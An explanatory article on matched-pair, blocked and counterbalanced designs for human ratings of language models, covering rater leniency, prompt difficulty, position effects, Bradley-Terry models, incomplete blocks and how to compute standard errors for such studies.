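# Matched-pair and blocked experimental designs in human evaluation of language models

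## What varies when people judge language models

In a human evaluation of a language model, people read the model's outputs and judge how good they are. Researchers run these studies for qualities that automatic tests measure poorly, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a reply, usually to find out whether a new model is better than an old one or a competitor's. The ratings depend not only on the models but also on the prompts, the raters and what the raters saw first. Matched-pair and blocked designs are ways of collecting ratings so that these other influences affect all the models alike. Statisticians worked out the main ideas in the 1920s for comparing fertilisers on uneven soil, and psychologists and food scientists developed related methods for human judgment.

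Suppose a company wants to know which of two chat models, A and B, gives better answers. It has ten raters and 100 prompts, half of them easy (a recipe, a birthday greeting) and half hard (a question about inheritance tax). A rating is one judgment by one rater, either a score for one output, say from 1 to 7, or a choice between two outputs. Even if A and B are equally good, A can get better ratings than B in the study.

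A lenient rater can raise one model's average score. Suppose five raters score model A's answers, another five score model B's, and one of A's raters gives every answer two points more than a colleague would. A's average rises by 0.4 points. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a real case with a stricter rater, in which they compared earlier and later months of one AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. One human reviewer scored recordings from March to August 2026. A second joined in late May and scored recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, because the second reviewer's lower scores hid an improvement of about 0.10 a month that appeared after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the difference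 between reviewers.

Easy prompts have much the same effect. Suppose the company collects A's answers to half of the prompts and B's answers to the other half, and 30 of A's 50 prompts are easy, compared with 20 of B's 50. If an easy prompt raises any model's score by one point, A's average gets a 0.2-point advantage.

A less obvious source of variation is the position effect, a change in an output's chance of being preferred that comes from where or when it appears. Suppose raters see two answers side by side and pick the better one, with A's answer always on the left. If they cannot tell the answers apart but pick the left one 55 times in 100, A wins 55 percent of the comparisons. A related effect is carryover, the influence of an earlier item on the judgment of a later one. For example, a mediocre answer may look worse straight after a brilliant one.

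### Chance error and bias

If the company repeated its study many times, each time randomly dividing ten new raters between the models, lenient raters would be assigned to A about as often as to B, and the errors would average out to zero. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of this chance error, and the estimate's variance is the square of its standard error.

More ratings reduce the chance error from differences among raters only if the new ratings come from additional raters. If one of ten raters is lenient, a thousand more scores from the same ten leave that rater with as much weight as before, whereas adding forty raters dilutes that person's influence. Likewise, reducing the chance error from differences among prompts requires additional prompts.

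The left-hand advantage biases the result, and more ratings do not average it out, because A is on the left in every repetition. With a million ratings, the company would have a very precise estimate of A's share of wins, but that estimate would still be 55 percent when it should be 50.

Whether an influence produces variance or bias depends on how the company assigns raters and orders answers. Leniency becomes a bias if raters choose which model to judge and the lenient ones mostly choose A. The position effect becomes chance error if a coin toss decides which answer goes on the left. Webster and Lark (2018) explain that in field trials, randomisation prevents a trend in the soil from biasing the experiment, while blocking makes the experiment more sensitive by removing the trend from the background variation. Similarly, random assignment and random order protect the company's comparison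 against bias. Comparing the models on the same prompts and with the same raters mainly reduces variance, although it also prevents bias when the prompts or raters were not chosen at random. None of these methods removes the effect of a preference about the answers themselves, such as a liking for long ones, because that preference applies to a model's answers regardless of assignment or order.

### The designs on the running example

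*Pairing* means comparing two models on their outputs for the same prompts and analysing the differences. Models A and B both answer all 100 prompts, and the analyst subtracts B's score from A's for each prompt. An easy prompt raises both scores, so the subtraction removes its effect. An analyst who collects paired answers but treats the two averages as if they came from unrelated sets of prompts will find the same gap between the models but usually overstate its standard error.

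*The human-authorship halo* (2025) used matched pairs of passages. Each of 30 stylistic exercises had one version by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by the model GPT-4, and 556 people chose which version better matched the target style. Because both versions attempted the same style, a style that was hard to imitate was hard for both Queneau and GPT-4. The study gave different groups of people different information about who had written the passages, presumably because judging two texts under one label would affect how a reader judged them under another. An experiment can thus match on one source of variation (here, the style) but not on another (here, the readers).

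A *block* is a set of ratings that share a source of variation, such as a rater or a prompt. The analyst compares the models within each block. The ratings of two answers to one prompt form a small block. With *crossed raters*, all ten people judge outputs of both models, so the lenient one gives A and B two extra points each. With *split raters*, different people judge different models, as in the first version of the company's study, so differences between raters get mixed up with differences between models.

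Crossing takes a lot of work when there are many models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), every participant asked each of ten models 62 questions and scored all 620 responses on a five-point scale, without seeing which model had produced each one. Participants reported that the scoring took them about 60 hours each.

Crossed raters can still judge the two models on different prompts. Rater 3 might score A's answer to prompt 17 and B's answer to prompt 60. The rater's leniency then cancels over their whole workload, but not within any one prompt. *Same-rater grouping* makes it cancel within each prompt too, by giving both answers to the same rater, who sees them one at a time. For example, rater 3 scores both answers to prompt 17, and another rater scores both answers to prompt 18.

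Having every rater judge every prompt is often impractical, so a study may have to use a balanced subset of the pairings. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared people reproducing published research results by hand with people doing so alongside an AI agent. Five evaluators each took ten of the 20 papers, five under each condition. Each paper went to two or three evaluators and was assigned at least once to each condition. This prevented a fast evaluator or an easy paper from appearing under only one condition.

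Blocking by rater removes differences in general leniency but not the *model-by-rater interaction*, meaning raters' differences in which model they favour. If rater 3 likes A's terse manner and rater 4 likes B's warmth, both preferences remain in the data after subtraction. Zhang and Esposito's study of interview reviewers shows how such disagreement can arise even when reviewers share a rubric. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the first on delays in the conversation but only 0.13 stricter on its structure. If they had compared a slow agent with a disorganised one, they might well have chosen different winners.

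The company also has to decide what a rater sees at one time. In *pointwise rating*, the rater sees and scores one output. In *side-by-side rating*, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and usually chooses between them. Side-by-side rating already pairs the outputs and has the same rater judge both, and a choice without a scale isn't affected by how generously the rater scores. However, one output has to be on the left and the other on the right, and the rater may judge each by contrast with the other. Outputs in pointwise rating also have positions, in the order the rater sees them.

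Either format can handle position in two ways. *Random order* means that chance decides each output's position in each rating. Over 100 ratings, a fair coin will put A on the left about 50 times, but in roughly one study in eighteen the split will be 60 to 40 or more uneven. *Counterbalancing* means that each model appears equally often in each position, so the company puts A on the left exactly 50 times. The two methods work well together. The company fixes the number at 50 and chooses at random which 50 ratings those are.

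The terms are easy to confuse in practice. *ComplLLM* (2026), a study of AI-supplied hints for judging conversations, gave each of its 232 participants four conditions in one of the 24 possible orders and described this as full counterbalancing. Since 232 is not a multiple of 24, the orders cannot all have occurred equally often, though the balance was close and probably adequate.

Ten models can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* therefore used a balanced Latin square, a short list of orders in which every model appears in every position equally often. The usual construction also makes each model follow each of the others equally often, which spreads carryover evenly.

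### Origins in field trials and taste tests

Rating studies took both the Latin square and the block from agriculture. Ronald Fisher joined the Rothamsted experimental station in England in 1919 to look through its records. He had introduced the principles of blocking and randomisation by 1925, according to *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990). Fisher explained the reasoning for them the following year in *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926). He gave two aims that experimenters had tended to confuse, which were to make a trial more precise and to obtain a valid estimate of its remaining error.

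Variation in the soil made it hard to compare treatments in field trials. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, described a 1910 trial on an acre of wheat that had been chosen because it looked uniform and was treated the same throughout. Yields still ranged from about 27 to about 37 bushels per acre across the plots, and neighbouring plots were more alike than distant ones. Fisher proposed dividing the land into blocks, each with as many plots as there were treatments, and giving each treatment one plot in every block. This removed differences between blocks from the comparison, however many blocks were used. Treatments were assigned at random within each block, so the remaining variation could provide a fair measure of error. Fisher also complained that some experimenters used this layout but calculated the error as if they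 had not, which is the same mistake as ignoring the pairs in a paired evaluation.

A companion paper, Wishart (1932), in *Methods of Field Experimentation and the Statistical Analysis of the Results*, works through two examples. The first is a potato trial with nine fertiliser treatments in each of four blocks, where differences between blocks made up about a quarter of the variation in yield. The second is a sugar-beet trial laid out as a Latin square, a four-by-four grid in which each of four treatments appears once in every row and once in every column. Rows and columns together made up nearly half of the variation. In a rating study, the rows can be raters and the columns can be positions in the viewing order. With two models, this gives the smallest possible square, in which one rater sees A first and the next sees B first.

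Experimenters in Ireland and Denmark had used such squares before Fisher, but in fixed patterns. Fisher chose the square at random. Speed records an objection to the whole approach, which is that Fisher concentrated on error within one experiment, and in farming that error is often far smaller than the variation from one year or place to the next. The objection also applies to language models, since a company that blocks carefully on ten raters and 100 prompts may learn a good deal about those raters and prompts but less about its users.

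Paired comparison has a separate root in psychology. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered people who compare things with no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. The impression that a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The law is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

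Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two specimens' true positions on the scale of excellence, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impressions fluctuate, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. $x_{12}$ is the share of judgments in favour of the first specimen, converted to standard deviations of the normal curve. It is 0 for a share of 50 percent and 1 for a share of 84 percent.

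The case for pairing depends on the correlation $r$ between the fluctuations in a judge's impressions of the two specimens. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both, which makes $r$ positive and the perceived difference between them steadier. If both fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 and the true gap is also 1, the judge picks the better specimen 76 percent of the time when $r$ is 0 and 84 percent when $r$ is 0.5. Thurstone also noted that an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which pushes $r$ below zero. He thought this contrast effect was slight for things as complex as handwriting and stronger for lifted weights or shades of grey, and left the question to experiment.

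Food scientists found both lenient and severe raters on tasting panels. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, noted that some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others used only part of it, and quoted two colleagues who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick". One remedy was to use fixed reference samples. *Response drift across frontier large language models* similarly trained its raters on answers with known scores. Another remedy was the incomplete block, a block too small to hold every treatment. Tasters tire quickly, so each sitting offers only a few samples, and a taster has to keep to one standard only during that sitting.

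The smallest useful block holds two samples. This explains the title under which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their method in 1952, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bradley Terry model* gives in full: *The rank analysis of incomplete block designs. I. The method of paired comparisons*. Their model gives each item a positive strength $\pi$ and sets the probability that A beats B at

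$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

The log-odds that one model beats another equal the difference between the logarithms of their strengths, so a model three times as strong as its rival wins 75 percent of the time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the same formula in 1929, for chess players, and notes that it gives results very similar to Thurstone's.

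In a small example from the 1952 paper, which Bradley later retold, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, the second judge in seven of ten. Their combined votes showed hardly any difference between the diets. The design was fully crossed, meaning each judge compared every diet with every other, so the disagreement reflected the judges' preferences and not which diets they had compared.

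## How much pairing and blocking can save in theory

The expression under the square root in Thurstone's law is the general formula for the variance of a difference, and it shows how much pairing can save. Let A and B be the scores that two models receive on the same prompt, and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which those scores lie above or below each model's average. Then

$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$$

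Over all the prompts that the company might have drawn, $a^2$ averages out to the variance of A, $b^2$ to the variance of B, and $ab$ to their covariance, which is positive when an easy prompt tends to raise both scores. So

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

If the models answer unrelated prompts, the covariance is zero and the two variances add up. If both scores have variance $s^2$ and correlate at $r$, the covariance is $rs^2$ and

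$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = 2s^2(1-r)$$

The variance of the average difference is the variance of a single prompt's difference divided by the number of prompts. Pairing therefore reduces it by a fraction equal to the correlation $r$. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, which has the same effect as doubling the number of prompts and lowers the standard error by 29 percent. Halving the standard error requires a correlation of 0.75. Pairing leaves the variance unchanged at zero correlation and increases it at a negative correlation. The reduction varies widely in practice. For image models, *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that pairing reduced the standard error by about 40 percent under one kind of image damage and by less than 10 percent under another.

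Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended paired analysis for automatic tests of language models because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. In Miller's example, two models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and correlate at 0.5. By the formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference on one question, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller gives 1/9, a reduction of one third, apparently by mistake, and uses it to calculate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 0.03 four times out of five. With 1/12, about 727 questions are enough.

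Randomness in the models' answers limits the correlation between their scores. Miller splits each score into a part that depends on the question and a random part that changes each time the model answers. The random parts of two models' scores are independent, so only the question parts contribute to the covariance. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Even if two models had the same probability on every question, their scores would correlate at only one third, so pairing would remove at most a third of the variance. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the random part is typically larger than the question part in paired comparisons on benchmarks. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the random part. In a human evaluation, though, someone has to rate each extra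 answer, and using those ratings on new prompts instead would reduce both parts.

### The parts of a rating

A human rating also depends on the rater, so it has more parts than an automatic score. The rating that rater $r$ gives to model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$ can be written as

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu_m + P_p + R_r + (PR)_{pr} + (MP)_{mp} + (MR)_{mr} + e_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the model's true average, which the company wants to know. The term $P_p$ is how easy the prompt is, and $R_r$ is how lenient the rater is in general. The term $(PR)_{pr}$ is a rater's reaction to a prompt, whichever model answers it. For example, an accountant may mark every answer about inheritance tax severely. A model's particular strength or weakness on a prompt is $(MP)_{mp}$, and $(MR)_{mr}$ is the model-by-rater interaction, such as rater 3's liking for terse answers. The residual $e_{mpr}$ is everything else,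 including the rater's moment-to-moment inconsistency. Each term except $\mu_m$ averages zero and has its own variance.

Researchers in educational and language testing have long split scores in this way to find out how much a mark depends on the examiner, the task and the day. They call the approach generalisability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models acting as raters, with prompt wording, choice of model and repeated runs as the sources of variation.

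The analyst also has to decide which terms to treat as random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which uses a similar equation, treats test items and prompt wordings as random because the researcher wants conclusions that extend to others that could have been used. It treats models as fixed because researchers choose them on purpose. Likewise, the company wants to compare A and B specifically, but across prompts and people in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that psychologists often treat only their participants as random and average over the words or faces that the participants saw. Such an analysis can find effects that disappear with a new set of words. An evaluation that averages over its prompts and considers only variation among raters carries the same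 risk.

If one rater scores both models' answers to one prompt, subtraction leaves

$$Y_{Apr} - Y_{Bpr} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + \big[(MP)_{Ap} - (MP)_{Bp}\big] + \big[(MR)_{Ar} - (MR)_{Br}\big] + \big[e_{Apr} - e_{Bpr}\big]$$

The prompt, rater and prompt-by-rater terms cancel because they are the same in both ratings. The model-by-prompt and model-by-rater interactions remain because they differ between the models, so no choice of pairs can remove them.

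### Four ways to use 400 ratings

Suppose the company can pay its ten raters for 400 ratings, 200 for each model. Each answer gets one rating, so the company needs 200 prompts if both models answer the same ones and 400 if they answer different ones. With split raters, five people judge A and five judge B. With crossed raters, each of the ten judges 20 answers from each model, and when the prompts are the same, the company uses same-rater grouping. The variances in the table are invented. Each entry under a design is a source's contribution to the variance of the difference between the two models' average ratings.

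| Source | Variance | Split raters, different prompts | Split raters, same prompts | Crossed raters, different prompts | Crossed raters, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.40 | 0.0040 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0 |
| Rater | 0.20 | 0.0800 | 0.0800 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt-by-rater | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Model-by-prompt | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Model-by-rater | 0.05 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
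| Residual | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| **Total** | 1.20 | 0.1095 | 0.1055 | 0.0195 | 0.0145 |
| **Standard error** | | **0.331** | **0.325** | **0.140** | **0.120** |

Each entry is twice the source's variance (once for each model) divided by the number of prompts, raters or ratings in each model's average. For example, the rater entry for split raters is 2 × 0.20 / 5 = 0.08. If A is really 0.4 points better than B, that gap is 1.2 standard errors with split raters and different prompts, which could easily be due to chance, and 3.3 standard errors with crossed raters and the same prompts.

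Pairing the prompts while the raters remain split lowers the standard error by only 2 percent, even though prompts vary more than anything else in the example. The prompt variance of 0.40 is averaged over 200 prompts per model, whereas the rater variance of 0.20 is averaged over only five people. Raters' leniency and preferences account for 91 percent of the variance with split raters and different prompts, and using the same prompts reduces neither. Even with unlimited shared prompts, the standard error would not fall below 0.316. To match the crossed design with the same 400 ratings, the company would need about 112 split raters instead of ten.

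Pairing prompts reduces the error much more when there are many raters. If 400 people give one rating each, the standard error is 0.110 with different prompts and 0.089 with the same ones, which means the variance is a third lower. The simple formula gives the same answer, because prompts contribute 0.40 of variance out of a total of 1.20, so two ratings that share only a prompt have a correlation of one third. When the raters are crossed, pairing prompts cuts the variance by about a quarter.

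If only one factor can be crossed with the conditions in this example, raters are a better choice than prompts, even though prompts have the larger variance. The choice depends on each variance divided by the number of units sampled, and the company has far fewer raters than prompts. Judd and colleagues suggest generally crossing the factor with the larger variance, which would favour prompts here. Their advice that enlarging the smaller of two very unequal samples usually helps more fits this example better.

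With crossed raters, the largest remaining source of error is the model-by-rater interaction. Rater 3's preference for terse answers shifts all 20 of that rater's comparisons in the same direction, so giving rater 3 more prompts only measures that preference more precisely. With ten crossed raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.100, however many prompts they judge. Spreading the same 400 ratings over 40 people, with five prompts each, lowers the standard error to 0.084. The interaction counts as error only because the company wants the result to apply to people other than the raters. If the ten raters were the only people who would ever use the chosen model, their preferences would be part of what the company wants to measure, and the standard error would be 0.067.

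The company might also have all ten raters judge the same prompts. With 400 ratings, they could cover only 20 prompts, and the standard error would be 0.167, compared with 0.120 when each rater has a separate set of 20. Model-by-prompt differences average out over fewer prompts, and the extra ratings of each answer don't make up for that. Judd and colleagues report that, in general, for the same number of responses per participant, giving everyone different items always yields more power (the probability of detecting a real difference) than giving everyone the same ones. They also calculated that with few items, power can level off far below 100 percent as the number of participants grows. They cite a research area where the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. When items are scarce, they suggest dividing participants into groups, each with its own set. Some overlap is still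 useful because it lets the company measure how much raters disagree about the same answer.

The value of same-rater grouping depends on the prompt-by-rater term. If the ten crossed raters judged the same prompts but different people rated A's and B's answers, the standard error would be 0.124, only slightly above 0.120. The prompt-by-rater term is only 0.10 in the invented figures, but it can be much larger. Judd and colleagues report a study by Hönekopp in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. General differences among the judges made up 15 percent of the variance, differences among the faces 26 percent, judges' individual reactions to particular faces 33 percent, and error 26 percent. If ratings of language models had the same proportions and no interactions with the model, same-rater grouping would cut the variance left by crossed raters and shared prompts by more than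 half. Judging an answer about tax differs from judging a face, so these figures are only a reason to measure the term before deciding against grouping.

### When there are too many models for each rater

With seven models, a complete block requires each rater to judge seven answers to the same prompt. In *Design-based Causal Inference for Incomplete Block Designs*, Koo and Pashley (2024) mention evidence that people who must work through every condition suffer stress and fatigue. For such cases they recommend incomplete blocks, which would each contain only some of the models. A set of incomplete blocks is *balanced* if every model appears equally often and every pair of models appears together in the same number of blocks.

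Seven models can be balanced in seven blocks of three: {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {5,6,1}, {6,7,2} and {7,1,3}. Each model appears three times and shares a block with each of the others once. For $v$ models in blocks of $k$, with each model appearing $n$ times, each pair of models must share $n(k-1)/(v-1)$ blocks. This has to be a whole number, so balance isn't possible for every size of study. Ten models in blocks of three, for example, need at least 30 blocks.

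Small blocks provide less information per rating. Suppose there are three models in blocks of two, and $w$ is the variance of a rating apart from what its block has in common. If each model has $n$ ratings, A meets B in $n/2$ blocks, and their direct comparison has variance $4w/n$. An analyst can also compare A with B indirectly, by adding A's lead over C to C's lead over B, which has variance $8w/n$. The best weighted average of the two has variance $8w/3n$. If every block held all three models, the variance would be $2w/n$, which is three quarters as large. This ratio is the *efficiency factor*, and for any balanced design it is

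$$E = \frac{v(k-1)}{k(v-1)}$$

In a balanced design with seven models, the efficiency factor is 0.58 when raters compare models in pairs and 0.78 when they compare them in threes. For pairs, it never falls below 0.5, however many models there are, because indirect comparisons make up for much of the information lost by having fewer direct ones. With seven models compared in pairs, 71 percent of the information about the difference between any two comes from their comparisons with the other five.

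The efficiency factor assumes that ratings are equally noisy in small and large blocks. The textbook chapter *Incomplete-Block Designs* drops this assumption when it compares two ways to collect 21 observations on seven treatments. In a rating study, these could be seven people who judge three models each or three people who judge all seven. The blocks of three are better if the variance within them is less than seven ninths of the variance within blocks of seven, so the shorter task must reduce the variance by more than 22 percent to make up for the lower efficiency. The smaller blocks also involve more raters, which helps with the model-by-rater interaction.

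Incomplete blocks are not always more precise than no blocks. With seven models and an analysis that uses only differences within blocks, blocks of two are more precise only if ratings in the same block have a correlation above 0.42. For blocks of three, the correlation must be above 0.22. In the company's example, two ratings by one person on one prompt share a variance of 0.70 out of a total of 1.20, so they correlate at 0.58. If each block had a new rater and a new prompt, blocks of two would estimate differences between models with 29 percent less variance than unblocked ratings.

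Reducing each rater's work can require many more raters. In the ten-model study described earlier, each participant spent about 60 hours scoring. Giving each person three models would have reduced this to about 18 hours, but with equally noisy ratings, the study would have needed about four and a half times as many participants to keep the same precision within blocks.

Simple averages lose the benefit of blocking in an incomplete design, because one model may have been scored by more lenient raters than another. Koo and Pashley show that the variance of the difference between simple averages still includes variation between blocks. The procedure in *Incomplete-Block Designs* begins by subtracting each block's average from the ratings in it. However, a strong model raises the average of its own block, so this step understates its lead. In the seven-model design, a model that is really 0.9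 points above the overall average comes out only 0.7 above, and multiplying by 9/7 corrects this. Side-by-side choices are blocks of two, and analysts usually fit a Bradley-Terry model to them, which combines direct and indirect comparisons in one step.

A balanced design suits a company that cares equally about every comparison. Mote (1958) proved in *On a Minimax Property of a Balanced Incomplete Block Design* that such a design makes the least precise comparison as precise as possible when the number of models, number of blocks and block size are fixed. The result applies to designs in which a chain of shared blocks links every model to every other. A company that mainly wants to compare one new model with six old ones may do better to put the new model in more of the blocks.

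### What pairing costs

A paired analysis has fewer *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the error. With ten prompts, an unpaired analysis has 20 scores and 18 degrees of freedom, while a paired analysis has ten differences and nine degrees of freedom. A 95 percent confidence interval then extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the estimate in the paired analysis, compared with 2.10 in the unpaired one. If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing widens the interval by about 8 percent, and it narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.14. With 100 prompts, pairing uncorrelated scores widens the interval by less than 1 percent.

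Apart from this cost, poorly chosen blocks usually do little damage. *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't* (2020) found that blocking on characteristics unrelated to the outcome does not raise the true variance above that of plain random assignment, provided the experimenter forms the blocks by a fixed rule from a random sample. *Insights on Variance Estimation for Blocked and Matched Pairs Designs* (2017) concluded more generally that blocking often, but not always, improves precision, and that any guarantee depends on how the experimenter obtained the units and the blocks. The damage is greater if the contrast effect Thurstone described makes the correlations negative.

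Anyone planning a study has to guess the correlation in advance. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) had nine people from each of ten countries judge how three versions of a system answered prompts about the evaluators' own cultures. Every evaluator saw all three answers to a prompt. The power calculation cautiously assumed a correlation of at least 0.2, and at 0.2 pairing removes a fifth of the variance. It gave at least a 99.8 percent chance of detecting an effect somewhat below medium size. However, the calculation was for a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which in its usual form treats only the evaluators as a random sample, so the 99.8 percent doesn't account for how the results might change with a different set of prompts.

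### Analysing the ratings in pairs

The simplest suitable analysis takes one difference per prompt and applies a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error. If the differences are far from normally distributed, the analyst can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks them by size. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, used the Wilcoxon test to compare scores on matched versions of the same question, although a language model, rather than people, gave most of those scores.

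McNemar's test is the usual choice for yes-or-no judgments. Suppose a rater finds A's answer acceptable on 80 of 100 prompts and B's on 70. An analyst who treats these as two unrelated sets of 100 gets a p-value of 0.10 (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good). Now suppose both answers were acceptable on 66 prompts, neither on 16, only A's on 14 and only B's on 4. McNemar's test leaves out the 82 prompts on which the models did equally well. Its p-value is the probability that 18 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4, which is 0.03.

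These tests assume that the differences are independent, but they aren't when one rater supplies 20 of them. If an analyst ran a paired t-test on all 200 differences from the company's crossed design with shared prompts, the calculated standard error would be about 0.070 instead of the true 0.120, because the test would count rater 3's preference for terse answers as 20 separate pieces of evidence. If A and B were equally good, about a quarter of such studies would find a significant difference, five times the intended 5 percent.

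One remedy is to average each rater's 20 differences and run the t-test on the ten averages. Another is to *cluster* the standard errors by rater, which allows ratings from the same rater to be related but treats different raters as independent. If several raters judge each prompt, the analysis must also allow ratings of the same prompt to be related. Prompts themselves can come in groups, such as successive turns of one conversation. Miller reports that clustering by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

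A mixed model can account for variation among raters and prompts together. It estimates the variances in the equation for a rating from the data and uses them to calculate the standard error. To account for the model-by-rater interaction, the analyst has to include a *random slope* for each rater, which lets the gap between the models differ from rater to rater. A *random intercept* for each rater accounts only for general leniency, which cancels anyway in a crossed design.

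Many analyses include intercepts but no slopes. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compared experts' scores for several AI counsellors using only intercepts for expert and transcript. If experts who scored more than one counsellor disagreed about which was better, its standard errors are probably too small. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also starts with intercepts alone, but advises adding slopes wherever the condition varies within a session or item, unless the software then fails to reach a solution. Such failures are more likely with only ten raters, who provide little information about how much preferences vary.

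Clustering standard errors at the wrong level can also produce false findings in a paired design. In *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2024) studied field experiments in which economists match villages in pairs, give a programme to one village in each pair and survey many people in both. The usual analysis includes a separate effect for each pair but clusters by village. Even if the programme does nothing, a test at the 5 percent level can then give a significant result up to 16.5 percent of the time.

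The error comes from counting the same information twice. After the analysis subtracts the pair's average, the two villages' deviations are exact opposites (if both have the same number of people). Clustering by village treats them as two independent observations, which halves the estimated variance. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar recommend clustering by pair. They tested both methods on data from 81 pairs of Moroccan villages, randomly assigning an imaginary programme 1,000 times for each of 82 outcomes. Clustering by village gave false positives about 17 percent of the time, and clustering by pair about 5 percent.

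All eight paired experiments in de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar's survey had clustered standard errors by village or an equivalent unit. Across 371 regressions from seven of them, clustering by pair reduced the number of significant effects from 161 to 108. The data for 131 of these regressions were not public, so de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar predicted the new standard errors from the pattern in the others. When the analysis leaves out the pair effects, clustering by village tends to overstate the standard error rather than understate it. In 54 such regressions, the correction raised the number of significant effects from 31 to 36.

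In the company's study, each rater corresponds to a pair of villages, and the rater's 20 scores for A and 20 scores for B correspond to the people in them. An analyst who includes an effect for each rater but clusters standard errors by rater-model combination halves the estimated variance in the same way. The problem largely disappears when each side of a pair has a single observation, such as one score per model from each rater, because standard software then makes an adjustment that roughly doubles the estimated variance.

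De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar also found that clustering by pair becomes less reliable with fewer than 20 pairs, and the company has only ten raters. The t-test on ten averages accounts for the small number through its nine degrees of freedom. Another option is a randomisation test, which does not assume a normal distribution. The analyst swaps the labels A and B for every possible subset of the raters, 1,024 in all, and counts how many of these give a gap at least as large as the real one. With ten raters, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002, which occurs when all ten favour the same model.

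## What balancing the order can and cannot do in theory

Pairing and blocking can't remove a position effect the way they remove the effect of an easy prompt or a lenient rater, because two outputs shown side by side can't both be on the left. Experimenters can only put each model in the favored position equally often.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and the output in first place wins with probability $0.5+d$. The company collects $n$ independent ratings and calculates A's share of the wins, which should be 0.5. If A always comes first, the expected share is $0.5+d$, so the estimate has a bias of $d$. If the company tosses a coin before each rating, A's overall chance of winning is 0.5. The bias disappears, and the variance of A's share is

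$$\frac{0.25}{n}$$

With exact counterbalancing, A's chance of winning is $0.5+d$ in one half of the ratings and $0.5-d$ in the other. The variance of a single rating is $(0.5+d)(0.5-d)$ in both halves, so the variance of A's share is

$$\frac{0.25-d^2}{n}$$

The variance under balanced order is $1-4d^2$ times the variance under random order. Random order adds $d^2/n$ because, by chance, it puts A first more often than B in some studies.

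The table applies this to 400 ratings of equally good models. In the strong case, the first output wins 86 percent of the time, as the top suggestion did on one code-completion platform. In the weak case, it wins 52.5 percent of the time, which matches the 5-point gap between positions in one dataset of human preferences.

| Order | A's expected share, strong case | Standard error | A's expected share, weak case | Standard error |
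|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 86% | 1.7 points | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| Random | 50% | 2.5 points | 50% | 2.5 points |
| Counterbalanced | 50% | 1.7 points | 50% | 2.5 points |

In the strong case, $d$ is 0.36 and counterbalancing reduces the variance by about 52 percent compared with random order, slightly more than doubling the number of ratings would. In the weak case, $d$ is 0.025 and the reduction is about 0.3 percent, so 400 counterbalanced ratings are as precise as 401 in random order. A fixed order would still be a serious mistake in the weak case, because its bias of 2.5 points would equal five standard errors with 10,000 ratings.

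If the models differ in quality, $d$ in the saving $d^2/n$ is half the gap between A's win rate when shown first and its win rate when shown second. As with pairing, the analysis has to take the design into account, because the standard formula for the variance of a share gives $0.25/n$ for either design, which overstates the balanced design's standard error by 44 percent in the strong case.

A study that randomizes the order can still get most of the benefit of balancing it if the positions were recorded. The analyst calculates A's win rate in first place and in second place separately, then averages the two. Even if A happened to come first in 60 of 100 ratings, the variance of this average is only 4 percent higher than with an exact 50–50 split.

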